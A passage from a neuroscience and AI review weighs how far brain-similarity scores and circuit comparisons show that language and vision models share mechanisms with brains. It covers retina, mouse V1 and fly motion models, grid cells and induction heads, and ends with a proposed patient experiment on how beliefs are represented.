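If brain scores could identify mechanisms, the correct model should score highest among the candidates. Nobody knows the correct model of the brain, so Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew. They recorded the activity of up to 3,000 units in each layer while the network processed 3,200 pictures of objects, then tried to predict that activity from six candidate image networks. One candidate had the same architecture as the recorded network and differed only in its random starting point.

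With the encoding model, the right architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers in three of the six targets. For some layers of ResNet18, in which information flows only forwards, the highest score went to CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. In a study of a real brain, a mistake like this would lead a researcher to infer feedback connections that don't exist.

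CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target, though others sometimes came close. It was more reliable when the researchers recorded all of the target's units and when they used realistic pictures instead of textures and noise. But when the exact architecture was missing from the list, as it always is with a brain, both measures had trouble identifying what kind of network the target was. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture, with 14 transformers, which use attention. For many layers, the two groups' scores overlapped too much to reliably distinguish them.

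These were ideal conditions, because artificial units have no noise and the researchers recorded far more of them than anyone records in a brain. With real recordings from macaques, the same researchers found that scores for very different networks varied by only two or three hundredths in three of four visual areas. In the fourth, the primary visual cortex, networks with the area's known properties built in scored significantly higher. A correct mechanism can therefore raise a network's brain score, at least where neuroscientists already know enough to build one in.

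### Stricter tests

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, separates the claims that a single score tends to merge. Jia's framework, L-PACT, has four levels:

- The model must predict held-out recordings better than nuisance features and better than the best of several scrambled versions of itself or random substitutes.
- Its pattern of similarity to different brain sites must resemble the pattern that brain sites show with one another.
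- Removing a proposed mechanism, such as sensitivity to the boundaries of phrases, must worsen predictions for the matching brain signals more than for others.
- The result must come close to the agreement between brain recordings.

Jia applied the tests to six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and to three sets of brain recordings from people listening to or watching stories. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any level. Looser rules would have produced many apparent successes. For example, model activity beat the nuisance features in 196 of the 414 comparisons at the first level, but lost to one of the stricter controls in all 196.

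This result may be weak evidence about the models. Only 35 of those 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with the recordings. Other researchers routinely get positive scores from similar models, so the processed data may have lost most of the signal that a language model could predict. The controls are also very demanding. Jia compared each model with the best of at least eight controls, and the best of eight noisy scores will often be high by luck. Some controls also keep real information about language, such as those that shuffle the order of the words but leave the words themselves unchanged.

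Jia ran several positive controls to show that the tests can be passed, but only a simulated signal passed all four levels. A brain recording used in place of the model passed the second and fourth levels in one dataset and failed them in another, and Jia didn't test it on the first and third. So nobody has yet shown that a human brain would pass all four levels. The failures at the third level also add little evidence, because Jia's rules required a model to pass the first level before it could pass the third.

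The levels are still worth distinguishing, particularly the third. A score for the mentalizing network would be much more informative if it fell when a researcher removed a model's belief mechanism but didn't change when they removed something else.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, asked how much of a similarity score remains when the match with the brain is deliberately destroyed. He trained three sizes of Pythia on 627 sentences from the passage experiments, both to predict the next word and to make the activity in one layer more similar to people's brain scans, as measured by CKA. In the smallest model, this raised the score from 0.10 to 0.34. For comparison, two halves of the participants scored about 0.54 against each other.

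Rahbar then trained other copies on random noise or on shuffled scans, which paired each sentence with the response to a different one. These copies scored 0.31 against the real scans. Across the three sizes, copies trained on these unrelated targets reached between 83% and 92% of the score. The remaining 0.03 to 0.07 was small but reliable.

Part of the explanation is that CKA isn't zero for unrelated data. Rahbar had reduced the scans to $k = 128$ dimensions, and there were $n = 627$ sentences. A random direction in a space of $n$ dimensions has, on average, a share $k/n$ of its squared length inside any given $k$-dimensional part of that space. Two unrelated sets of scans, each spread evenly over 128 dimensions, should therefore score about

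$$\frac{k}{n} = \frac{128}{627} \approx 0.20 .$$

Rahbar measured a CKA of 0.204 between the real scans and the shuffled ones, and the formula also held at 32, 64 and 256 dimensions. Language models can score lower than this because their activity is usually concentrated in fewer dimensions, and the model that wasn't trained for alignment scored only 0.10. Training towards any target of this kind probably spreads a model's activity over more dimensions, which would raise its CKA with the real scans even if the target were unrelated to them.

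Rahbar trained the models to increase the quantity he measured, and measured it on the training sentences, so the figure of 83% to 92% doesn't apply to ordinary brain scores. An encoding model fitted to shuffled scans and tested on new passages should score about zero. But a similarity score still needs to be compared with the score for unrelated data, which may not be zero.

### Training models away from the brain

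If brain scores reflected only nuisance factors, lowering a model's score shouldn't make it worse at language. Merlin and Toneva (*When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, 2026) tested this with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, using brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme.

Merlin and Toneva added a component that learned to predict the scans from the model's activity, and reversed the training signal it sent back to the model. As the component learned to predict the scans, the model changed in ways that made this harder, while still learning to predict words in the same text. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but with the scans in the wrong order, so there was no real connection between text and brain activity to remove. They kept only pairs of models that predicted words equally well but differed significantly in how well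 they predicted the scans. With BERT and *Harry Potter*, for example, they found such pairs for six of the eight participants.

On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language, the models that had lost their match with the brain did worse overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed significance on *Harry Potter* ($p = 0.055$) and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where training had removed less of the match.

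The information that predicts brain activity therefore overlaps with information that is useful for language, which is good evidence that the scores don't consist only of nuisance effects. It isn't evidence of a shared mechanism, because scans of people reading contain information about the text. A model trained to discard whatever predicts those scans must discard some information about words and sentences, and training with scrambled scans doesn't require the same loss. A more demanding control would remove information that predicts another property of the text, such as each sentence's topic, and check whether the models' performance drops just as much.

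Merlin and Toneva also trained models to match the scans better, and these models beat the copies trained on scrambled scans in every setting. But only the copies had gone through the reversed training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the brain data. The models trained to match the scans better also usually, but not always, beat the original models. Rahbar found no such benefit. His smallest model scored 74.5% on a grammar test after training on real scans and 74.1% after training on text alone, which is not a significant difference. The two studies used different training objectives and tests, so each result could hold in its own setting. It may also be easier to damage a model by removing information than to improve it with a few hundred scans, since the model has probably already learned most of what the scans could add by training on ordinary text.

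### Scores for the mentalizing network

The main scores in these studies come from language regions or large parts of the brain, not from the mentalizing network alone. Schrimpf and colleagues report that models scored higher in the language network than elsewhere. The study of Mandarin, English and French found above-chance predictions in the language regions and in transmodal areas, a broad category that includes much of the mentalizing network. Neither result separates reasoning about mental states from the other processing involved in following a story.

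The closest evidence comes from *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*. The researchers used a language model to propose what the poorly predicted parts of people's brain responses to stories had in common. The two main themes were social and emotional intelligence and physical common sense. GPT-2 XL matched the brain recordings better after further training on material about these themes. This suggests that models of that generation matched the brain least well on the kind of content that engages the mentalizing network. However, GPT-2 XL can't reliably answer false-belief questions, so the result may not apply to models that can. A 2026 review, *Linguistics and human brain*, notes that comparatively little of this research examines pragmatic reasoning or what speakers intend to communicate.

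A language model could score well on the mentalizing network without representing what anyone believes, so a high score would need to be compared with an unusually good baseline. Because the right TPJ responds mainly to thoughts, a single number that marks whether a sentence is about someone's thoughts would predict much of that region's activity. Any language model has units that respond to words such as "thinks" and "believes", and the regression would give weight to those units.

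A researcher would have to show that the model still improves the prediction when the regression already includes that number, along with sentence length, position and word meaning. A better test would use stories like Nadia's, each written in versions that differ in a single detail, which decides whether the character knows that the keys have moved. The wording would be nearly constant, so a score based on the differences between versions would depend on how the model and the brain respond to that detail. The test would need many stories, because the differences are likely to be small compared with the noise.

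### Controls to ask for

A reader evaluating a brain score should first check that the researchers held out whole passages or stories for testing and chose the best layer without using the test data. The researchers should report the raw correlation and the noise ceiling alongside the normalized score. They should also include simple features in the same regression as the model's activity, and repeat the analysis with an untrained model and with recordings assigned to the wrong stimuli.

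The test should also include a new kind of stimulus. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) shows why, using a simulated zebrafish whose circuit is fully known. An automated search found models that predicted the simulated neurons extremely well on test data of the same kind as the training data, but failed on other stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts. The search found the mechanism when it was given information about the circuit's wiring. For belief reasoning, a model fitted to stories about moved objects could be tested on stories about misunderstood remarks, but the wiring information is not yet available.

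Significance tests should treat each person as one observation, because the thousands of voxels in one brain are not independent. In a separate experiment on grammar in 17 languages, Rahbar found an effect that was highly significant when he counted all 272 pairs of languages as observations ($p = 0.0006$), but not when he counted the languages themselves ($p = 0.155$).

Anyone who claims that one model fits better than its rivals should show that their method can tell those models apart. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* describes a way to check this, using 20 vision models and people's judgements of which picture is the odd one out. The researchers generated artificial judgements from each model, fitted all 20 models to them, and checked whether the model that produced them fitted best. The same check would work with simulated brain recordings if the simulation includes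 realistic noise.

Finally, a match should hold across measures and reflect how brain regions relate to one another. *Only Brains Align with Brains* points out that the ranking of vision models changes with the measure, and proposes that a model should reproduce the characteristic pattern of similarities between brain regions. For instance, a model of belief reasoning should have some part that predicts activity in the TPJ and the dmPFC better than in the language network, and disabling the model's belief mechanism should reduce that difference.

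## Cases where a model circuit has been compared with a brain circuit

A high brain score means that a model's activity helps to predict brain activity, but it doesn't show which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the brain. In a few areas of neuroscience, researchers have compared single units with single cells, or a model's connections with an animal's. The most detailed comparisons concern vision in animals, and none of those described here concerns beliefs. They give the best idea of how close a match can get and what researchers need to establish one.

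### The retina

Neuroscientists know much of the retina's circuit, so they can check whether a network has learned the same one. Light-sensitive cells send signals to bipolar cells, which send them on to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells adjust the signals along the way. ON bipolar cells respond when the light gets brighter, and OFF bipolar cells respond when it gets darker.

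In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) studied a three-layer network that several of them had earlier trained to predict how salamander ganglion cells fire during films of natural scenes. Its predictions were almost as accurate as the cells' own variability allows. It also reproduced the cells' responses to eight kinds of artificial stimulus that were not in its training data.

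One of these stimuli is a regular series of flashes. A ganglion cell fires a little after each flash, but if the experimenter leaves a flash out, the cell fires a large burst about when its next response was due. At 6 to 12 flashes per second, the delay before the burst grows in proportion to the interval between flashes. The retina must therefore briefly keep some trace of the rhythm.

To find out how the network does this, Tanaka and colleagues calculated how much each unit in the first layer contributes to the output. They used integrated gradients, a method that raises the stimulus from blank to full contrast and adds up the output's sensitivity to each unit along the way. The predicted firing rate $r$ then splits exactly into one contribution per unit:

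$$r(t) = \sum_i \mathcal{G}_i(s)\, z_i(t),$$

where $z_i$ is the filtered stimulus that reaches unit $i$, and $\mathcal{G}_i(s)$ is the average effect of a small change in $z_i$ as the contrast rises towards the stimulus $s$. The first layer has 10,368 units, but these are only eight kinds of filter repeated across the image. When a flash fills the whole screen, all copies of a filter receive the same input, so the researchers could add up their contributions and work with eight numbers. They kept only the filters with large contributions and checked that this smaller network still produced the response.

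Explaining the response to the missing flash required three filters, one that acts like an OFF cell and two that act like ON cells. The OFF filter produces most of the small responses to ordinary flashes, and the two ON filters produce the burst. One ON filter peaks early and has a long tail, so it adds up several recent flashes and contributes more when the flashes come faster. The other peaks later and responds only to the last flash, so its contribution doesn't depend on the rhythm. The burst therefore peaks sooner when the flashes are faster, because the early filter contributes more of it.

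This explanation was new. According to an older one, bipolar cells oscillate in time with the flashes, but direct recordings suggest that they don't. Another, based on one ON and one OFF pathway, explains why the burst starts at different times but not why its peak shifts.

For three other responses, the network's mechanism matched explanations that neuroscientists had already proposed. For example, ganglion cells fire sooner when the change in contrast is larger. In the network, dimming the light excites the ganglion cell through a fast OFF pathway, and then a slower ON pathway inhibits it. A larger change strengthens this delayed inhibition, which cuts off the late part of the response, so the response peaks earlier.

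Drug experiments on real retinas add causal evidence. They suggest that the retina needs ON bipolar cells to produce the burst after a missing flash, and that it needs both ON and OFF cells in order to fire sooner after larger changes. The network relies on the corresponding pathways for both responses. But a drug that blocks ON cells in general can't show whether the retina has one ON pathway or two, and the new explanation depends on the second.

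Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2023) compared the network's internal units with interneurons, the cells between the light-sensitive cells and the ganglion cells. The units' activity correlated highly with that of interneurons recorded in separate experiments. This is stronger evidence than good predictions of ganglion cell responses, because the network was trained to predict only those responses, without any data on interneurons.

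The simple circuits that Tanaka and colleagues extracted, with two or three fixed pathways, don't show how the network changes the weight $\mathcal{G}_i(s)$ with the stimulus. When a moving bar suddenly reverses, for example, nonlinear steps in the later layers make the weights quickly change sign. The network also has no recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it over time. Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes*, found such connections important in their own retina model. A network without them might reproduce part of what the retina does by other means.

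### Neurons that respond to a change in texture

For the retina, researchers trained the network on recordings from the cells they wanted to explain. A match would be more surprising if a network trained without any brain data developed a feature that biologists later found in an animal.

The best candidate is a group of 15 units in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Schubert and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that each unit responds when one side of a small patch of the image contains fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurry. A typical trigger is a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background. The units also respond away from the edges of objects, such as where a music player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen. Each unit responds most strongly to a certain orientation, and together the units cover the full 360 degrees.

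Schubert and colleagues also used the network's weights to work out how it builds these units. The previous layer contains some units that respond to fine texture and others that respond to coarse patterns, both largely regardless of orientation. The fine-texture units excite a detector for "fine on the left, coarse on the right" from the left and inhibit it from the right, while the coarse-pattern units do the reverse. In the next layer, the detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units there with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries.

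The researchers found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In the three networks whose weights they analysed this way, the detectors again combined a fine-texture component with a coarse one. The detectors are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one network's training.

The possible biological counterpart comes from the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026), first posted as a preprint in 2023, the researchers didn't set out to look for such cells. They wanted to know how much an image can change while still strongly activating the same neuron. Their method, called an inception loop, works as follows:

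1. Show a mouse 5,100 photographs and record thousands of V1 neurons.
2. Overnight, train a network to predict each neuron's response to any image.
3. Use the network to create 20 images for each neuron that differ as much as possible from one another, but should all produce at least 85% of the response to the neuron's best image.
4. The next day, show these images to the mouse while recording the same neurons.

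The created images reached 75% of the response to the best image, close to the predicted 85%. They showed that many neurons divide their receptive field (the part of the scene to which a neuron responds) into two areas, one where the neuron responds to almost any piece of a certain texture and one where it needs a particular pattern in a particular place. New images that the researchers built from this description produced 86% as much activity as the original 20, while images made entirely of shifting texture produced only 31%. About three-quarters of neurons also responded best to finer detail in the texture area than in the fixed-pattern area.

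The network in step 2 is itself an image network, but the recordings on the second day make it unlikely that the network introduced the pattern. The researchers also got similar images with a different type of network. Not all of the results have this support. For example, the finding that 99% of neurons prefer images with a boundary to images with a single uniform grating is a prediction of the trained network, and the researchers didn't test it by showing those images to mice.

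Ding and colleagues write in their discussion that these neurons closely parallel the units in InceptionV1 and that the feature may be common to biological and artificial vision. The abstract of the earlier preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), made the stronger suggestion that universal visual representations govern both kinds of system. The published abstract doesn't mention artificial networks in this context. The more cautious wording is right, because the comparison rests on a description that fits both the neurons and the units and includes no score for how similarly they respond to the same images.

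The detectors in InceptionV1 and the mouse may well differ in detail. InceptionV1 builds both halves of its detectors from units that respond to fine or coarse patterns in general, so both halves should keep responding when the pattern shifts, but in the mouse neurons only one half does. When Ding and colleagues created images with shifting textures in both halves, the predicted response fell to 69% of its level with one half fixed. Researchers could check this difference without animals by running step 3 on the 15 units in InceptionV1.

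A shared circuit would also require the mouse neurons to get their input in the same way, with fine-texture cells feeding one side and coarse-pattern cells the other. Ding and colleagues examined wiring in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse with a reconstruction of its neurons' connections. They measured how varied each neuron's effective images are, on a scale where 0 corresponds to an ideal simple cell and 1 to an ideal complex cell, the two classic types of V1 neuron. In 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron scored on average 0.16 higher than the sending one, compared with 0.14 higher in pairs that ran close together without connecting (p = 0.04). The effect is small and based on only 19 sending neurons, but it suggests that connections tend to run toward neurons with more varied effective images. It doesn't show how a neuron comes to prefer fine detail on one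 side.

### Motion detection in the fly

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a network built from the fruit fly's wiring. Each unit represents an identified neuron, and two units are connected only if their neurons are connected in the fly. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

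The wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two cells, but not how strong a single synapse is or how quickly a cell responds. The researchers assumed that response speed is the same for all cells of a type, and that synapse strength is the same for all connections between the same two types, which left 734 unknown numbers. They set these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. Because training can produce different values each time, they trained 50 networks and focused on the ten that detected motion best.

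They then compared the networks' responses with published recordings from 26 studies. For 32 cell types, biologists already knew whether the cells respond more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction across the networks was right for all 32, and the best network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to the direction of motion, while the cells that feed into them don't.

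The network's mechanism for detecting direction also matches the one supported by recordings from real T4 cells. A T4 cell in the network gets fast excitation and, from a slightly different position, delayed inhibition. When something moves in the preferred direction, the excitation arrives before the inhibition can cancel it, but when it moves the other way, the two arrive together.

Lappalainen and colleagues tested which ingredients were necessary by removing them one at a time. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted well whether cells prefer brighter or darker light, so that success reflects the wiring more than the training. But these networks were poor at predicting which cells respond to the direction of motion. Networks that could do the task but included only which cell types connect, not the individual connections, also predicted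 neural activity poorly.

Networks with identical wiring, trained on the same task to almost the same performance, can still work differently. In real flies, T4c cells prefer upward motion. In the 50 networks, these cells preferred upward motion in one group, preferred downward motion in a second, and had no preference in a third. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the first group and 5.316 for the second, a difference of less than half a percent. The second group also had the preferences of two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, reversed.

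The model also wrongly predicts the response of a cell type called Tm4, and it leaves out electrical synapses and chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave. The researchers didn't train the model on the published results, but they knew those results when they designed it, so predictions for cells that nobody has recorded yet would be a stricter test. For instance, the networks suggest that five more cell types may respond to the direction of motion. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, makes such predictions from the wiring alone, without training a network, and proposes that six other cell types in the fly belong to a circuit for seeing shapes.

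The network has the fly's circuit because the researchers copied it. They found that the circuit and a task are enough to predict much of what the cells do. A language model starts with neither brain wiring nor labelled cell types, so any similarity of this sort would have to come from training.

### Grid cells and the effect of design choices

Networks for navigation seemed to show that training alone can produce a brain-like mechanism. As a rat walks around a room, each of its grid cells fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a network to track its position from its speed and direction, and about a quarter of the units in one of its layers developed grid-like patterns. The researchers then used this network in an artificial agent that had to find its way to a goal. Disabling the most grid-like units hurt the agent's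 performance more than disabling randomly chosen ones.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) objected that such results depend on how researchers set up the training. The networks learn to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which is active around one location. Schaeffer and colleagues trained thousands of networks with different settings and found that most learned to track position but few developed grid-like units. These units appeared reliably only with particular settings, above all when a zone of inhibition surrounded each simulated place cell's preferred location. They argued that real place cells don't show this pattern, and that researchers had arrived at it because it gave the desired result.

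In a reply from the same year, Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues defended the networks. They had a mathematical theory of which training targets should lead to grids, and they argued that many of the failed networks used settings for which the theory predicts no grids. Their reply answers the charge that the grids are a mystery or an accident, but it doesn't fully answer the charge about biology. If grids follow from a target that researchers chose, the networks explain grid cells only if the brain has something like that target.

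A mechanism found in one trained network might not appear if the network were trained differently. This is less of a concern for the high-low frequency detectors, since they appear in several architectures. Steele and colleagues found their router for beliefs in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2, which is fairly good evidence that it doesn't depend on one model's training. But all three are transformers trained on large collections of text, so the range of networks tested is still fairly narrow.

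### Recall and language

Two comparisons concern attention heads in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

Induction heads continue patterns that occurred earlier in a text. If "Nadia Petrova" appears in a text and "Nadia" comes up again later, an induction head attends to the word that followed "Nadia" the first time and makes "Petrova" more likely. This helps the model pick up a pattern from its input without further training, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

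*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model, a theory of how people recall lists of words. According to this theory, each word becomes linked to a mental context that changes slowly over the list. Recalling a word also brings back its context, which then cues words from nearby in the list. This explains why, after recalling a word, people tend to recall one of its neighbours, more often the next word than the previous one.

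Ji-An and colleagues argue that induction heads resemble the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human episodic memory in mechanism as well as in output. In language models, they found heads that behave like CMR mainly in the middle and later layers, and these heads showed biases similar to those in human recall. Experiments that disabled the heads suggest that they help cause in-context learning.

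This comparison is more specific than a brain score because it identifies the steps that the two systems are supposed to share. But it compares a model with a theory, CMR, which describes what people recall and in what order. Other processes might produce the same pattern, so even if a head works like CMR, concluding that it works like human memory requires separate evidence that the brain works like CMR. Studying the heads can't supply that evidence.

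In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) used what individual attention heads in the language model BERT add to the representation of each word to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. The activity was recorded with fMRI, a relatively coarse method. Different heads were better at predicting activity in different parts of the language network.

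Attention heads are a sensible choice because we can often say what a head does, such as linking a verb to its object. But a brain area whose activity a head predicts may not do the same thing as the head. A head that links verbs to objects also carries information about which verbs and objects are in the story, and the area might respond to that information without doing any linking. The comparison also has the usual problems of brain scores, including the need for simple baselines.

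*Making sense of transformer success* points out that nobody designed the mechanisms of a transformer with the brain's language processing in mind. Image networks, by contrast, have a sequence of stages that vaguely resembles the visual pathway. Because researchers didn't build in any similarity between transformers and the brain, finding one is more interesting, but there is also no particular reason to expect one attention head to correspond to one brain area.

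### How close the matches come

The table gives each case the highest grade of similarity for which there is good evidence. The four grades, from the beginning of the report, are same behaviour, similar representations, same algorithm and same circuit.

| Model mechanism | What researchers compared it with | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways in a retina network | Ganglion cells, separately recorded interneurons and drug experiments | Similar representations, and probably the same algorithm for some responses | Blocking all ON cells can't test the proposed second ON pathway |
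| High-low frequency detectors | Neurons in mouse V1 | Similar representations, but only by description | No measured comparison on the same images |
| Motion detection in a fly network | Published recordings from 26 studies | Same algorithm for T4 cells; same wiring by design | No recordings made to test new predictions |
| Grid-like units | Known firing patterns of grid cells | Similar representations under some training choices | Depends on a training target that may not exist in the brain |
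| Induction heads | A psychological theory of recall | Same algorithm if the theory is right | No brain recordings |
| Attention heads in BERT | fMRI of people listening to stories | Similar representations at the scale of brain areas | An area may share a head's information without doing what the head does |

None of the networks that learned their own connections has reached the highest grade. The retina network comes closest, and its researchers had the advantage of training it directly on the output of the circuit they wanted to explain.

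### What the best cases had that mental-state reasoning lacks

In both the retina and the fly, researchers knew the cell types in advance, so they could ask questions with definite answers, such as whether a unit in the retina network behaves like an ON bipolar cell. Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues (2024), in *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*, found that neurons in the mouse retina fall into separate groups according to the features they respond to, whereas those in V1 form a continuous range. Comparisons therefore lose this advantage by V1. The neurons Ding and colleagues studied also lie along a continuum, so whether a neuron has a high-low frequency preference is a matter of degree.

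Sorting retinal cells into types does not by itself explain how their circuits work. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, a study of mouse ganglion cells, used a neural network to search for the stimuli that excite each cell most. Explaining how the circuit produces those preferences requires targeted experiments on the cell types.

Researchers have no established type of human neuron to match with a language model unit that responds to false beliefs. The neurons that Jamali and colleagues recorded in patients seem to carry a mixture of signals, and the connections between those neurons are unknown.

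Researchers also had far more control over the input in the vision studies. Ding and colleagues showed each mouse 5,100 images for half a second each. In the experiment with patients, a story and its question took about ten seconds, so 5,100 of them would take more than 14 hours, even without pauses or time to answer. Creating a story that strongly activates a chosen neuron is also much harder than creating an image that does. A computer can adjust an image pixel by pixel and predict the effect of each small change, but a small change to a story often makes it mean something different or nothing at all.

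The mouse and retina studies could also test predictions on recordings that played no part in building the model. In the mice, researchers returned to the same neurons the next day. In the retina, separate experiments had recorded the interneurons. Jamali and colleagues recorded during an operation, and the electrodes were moved once the research was over, so a researcher who worked out overnight which story would best test a neuron could not find that neuron again.

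Researchers can say precisely what a system must do to pass a false-belief test, and can train or select models that do it. Results from the fly suggest that matching the task alone may reveal little about individual neurons. Networks that could detect motion, but lacked the detailed wiring, predicted the activity of individual cells poorly, even though they had the right cell types and the researchers knew which types connect. A language model that passes false-belief tests has less in common with the brain than those networks had with the fly's, so we have no good reason to expect its units to match particular neurons, however well it does on the task. Coarser similarities are still possible, as they are between image networks and whole areas of the visual cortex.

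Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when training on a task is enough to recover a network's mechanism. They used artificial networks that classify handwritten digits as stand-ins for brains, then trained copies on the same task, giving them the original's connections but not the connection strengths. When each neuron had 10% of the possible connections, the median correlation between the responses of corresponding neurons in the original and the copy was 0.85. With 80% of the connections, it fell to 0.38. When the copies were also given rough estimates of the strengths, it was above 0.9 in every case. A task therefore narrows down the mechanism only when other facts have already ruled out most of the alternatives.

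Some of those facts can come from measuring how cells respond instead of from a wiring diagram. In the fly networks, knowing that real T4c cells prefer upward motion was enough to pick out the group of networks that also matched the real Mi4 and Mi9 cells. This worked because the competing mechanisms implied different responses in all three cell types. Researchers who study reasoning about beliefs can't yet map the circuit involved, but they can still reject a proposed mechanism if they find a measurement for which it and its rivals imply different results.

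## Turning a model's belief mechanism into a test on people

Neuroscientists can use a mechanism found in a language model without knowing whether the brain has it, as long as it lets them predict a measurement that a rival mechanism wouldn't produce. The preprint *Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* describes two routes. On the mechanism-to-brain route, researchers work out how a model does a task and turn the answer into a hypothesis about neurons. On the brain-to-mechanism route, they start from an observed match between a model and brain recordings and look for the model components behind it. What they learn on one route limits what they can plausibly propose on the other. When the model and the recordings don't match, researchers revise both the analysis of the model and the hypothesis about the brain.

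### An example of each route

Lindsay (2023), in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a case in which researchers found a mechanism in artificial agents and then tested for it in mice. They trained thousands of agents to manipulate an object and found many units that represented either how good the current situation was or what to do next. Silencing these units showed that the agents relied on them. The researchers then recorded and disrupted neural activity in mice, and confirmed that the same kinds of representation emerge and play a role there.

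Behaviour alone often can't settle such questions. In another of Lindsay's examples, image networks with several kinds of feedback connection all reproduced how human object recognition develops over time, though their internal dynamics differed. The researchers needed brain scans to favour one kind.

*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) gives an example of the brain-to-mechanism route. Language models trained only on text can, oddly, predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva's team suspected that word length explained this, since words with more letters usually have more sounds. When they removed a model's information about word length, it could no longer predict that activity. Tanaka and colleagues worked in a similar direction when they analyzed the inner workings of a network that already predicted the firing of retinal cells.

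Toneva says that her team caught the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. They understand the mentalizing network much less well, and nobody has established a match between it and a model that would be worth tracing back. The mechanism-to-brain route is therefore more practical for beliefs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may compute things differently from whatever produced its training data. Its mechanism is therefore only a source of hypotheses, which researchers need to test with evidence from outside the interpretability analysis.

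### A design for an experiment

Nobody seems to have run the experiment proposed below. It starts from the slot and router that Steele and colleagues found in several models. The slot holds a value such as "blue" without marking whose view it belongs to, and the router selects a view when the question comes. The rival account is that people have a dedicated store for other people's beliefs, and so represent "the drawer" differently when Nadia thinks her keys are there than when they really are there.

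A patient with implanted electrodes hears a story about Nadia's keys. Across versions of the story, the keys end up in either the drawer or the coat pocket, Nadia thinks they are in one or the other, and all four combinations occur equally often. If every belief were false, the believed location would always be the opposite of the real one, so a decoder for one would also decode the other with its answers reversed.

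After the story, a symbol on a screen shows whether the patient should answer from Nadia's view or from reality. One second later, a picture of one of the two places appears, and the patient presses a button to say whether it is the right one. The patient can't prepare a particular button press before the picture appears.

The researchers train a decoder to tell, from neural activity during that one second, whether Nadia thinks the keys are in the drawer or the pocket. They train it only on trials about her view, then test it on trials about where the keys really are. They also make the other comparisons in this table.

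| Measurement | Expected with a slot and router | Expected with a dedicated belief store |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained on where Nadia thinks the keys are, tested on where they really are | Works as soon as the real place is readable at all | Fails at first, but may work later in the second |
| The same decoder, tested on reality questions in false-belief stories only | Names the real place | Guesses, or names the place where Nadia thinks they are |
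| The same decoder, tested on the place shown in an outdated photograph | Works | Fails |
| Decoder for whose view the symbol asks about | Works for both places | Probably works for both places |
| Decoder trained on beliefs that the story states, tested on beliefs that the patient must infer | Works | Works |

Only the first three rows separate the two accounts. Anyone who answers both kinds of question correctly must register which kind is being asked, so a signal for the requested view is expected under either account. A store for beliefs would presumably also hold both stated and inferred ones, so a decoder failure in the last row would count against both accounts.

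The row about photographs relies on the companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), in which Steele and colleagues found the same slot and router for depictions as for beliefs. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) also found attention heads that matter equally for outdated beliefs and outdated photographs, but this adds only a little support because the work is an undergraduate thesis.

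Timing matters in the first row. Even with a dedicated store, the patient has to retrieve "the drawer" from it to answer, and after that the answer may look the same in the brain whichever question prompted it. If the decoder starts to work on reality questions only late in the second, the result fits either account.

### Checking the prediction on a model first

Steele and colleagues exchanged activity between runs to show that the slot is shared. Researchers can't exchange activity between patients, and a decoder may give a different result. If the decoder can use all the recorded activity, it may rely on features that occur only with beliefs, and then fail on reality even though a shared slot exists.

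The opposite mistake would be to conclude that the slot account is wrong because some neurons distinguish a believed place from a real one. A probe could also tell belief from reality at the colour word in a model that has the slot.

So researchers should first run the whole analysis on a language model that has the slot, using a few hundred randomly chosen units with realistic noise added, and then on a network they have built with a separate belief store. If the analysis can't distinguish the two networks, it won't distinguish the two accounts in a patient.

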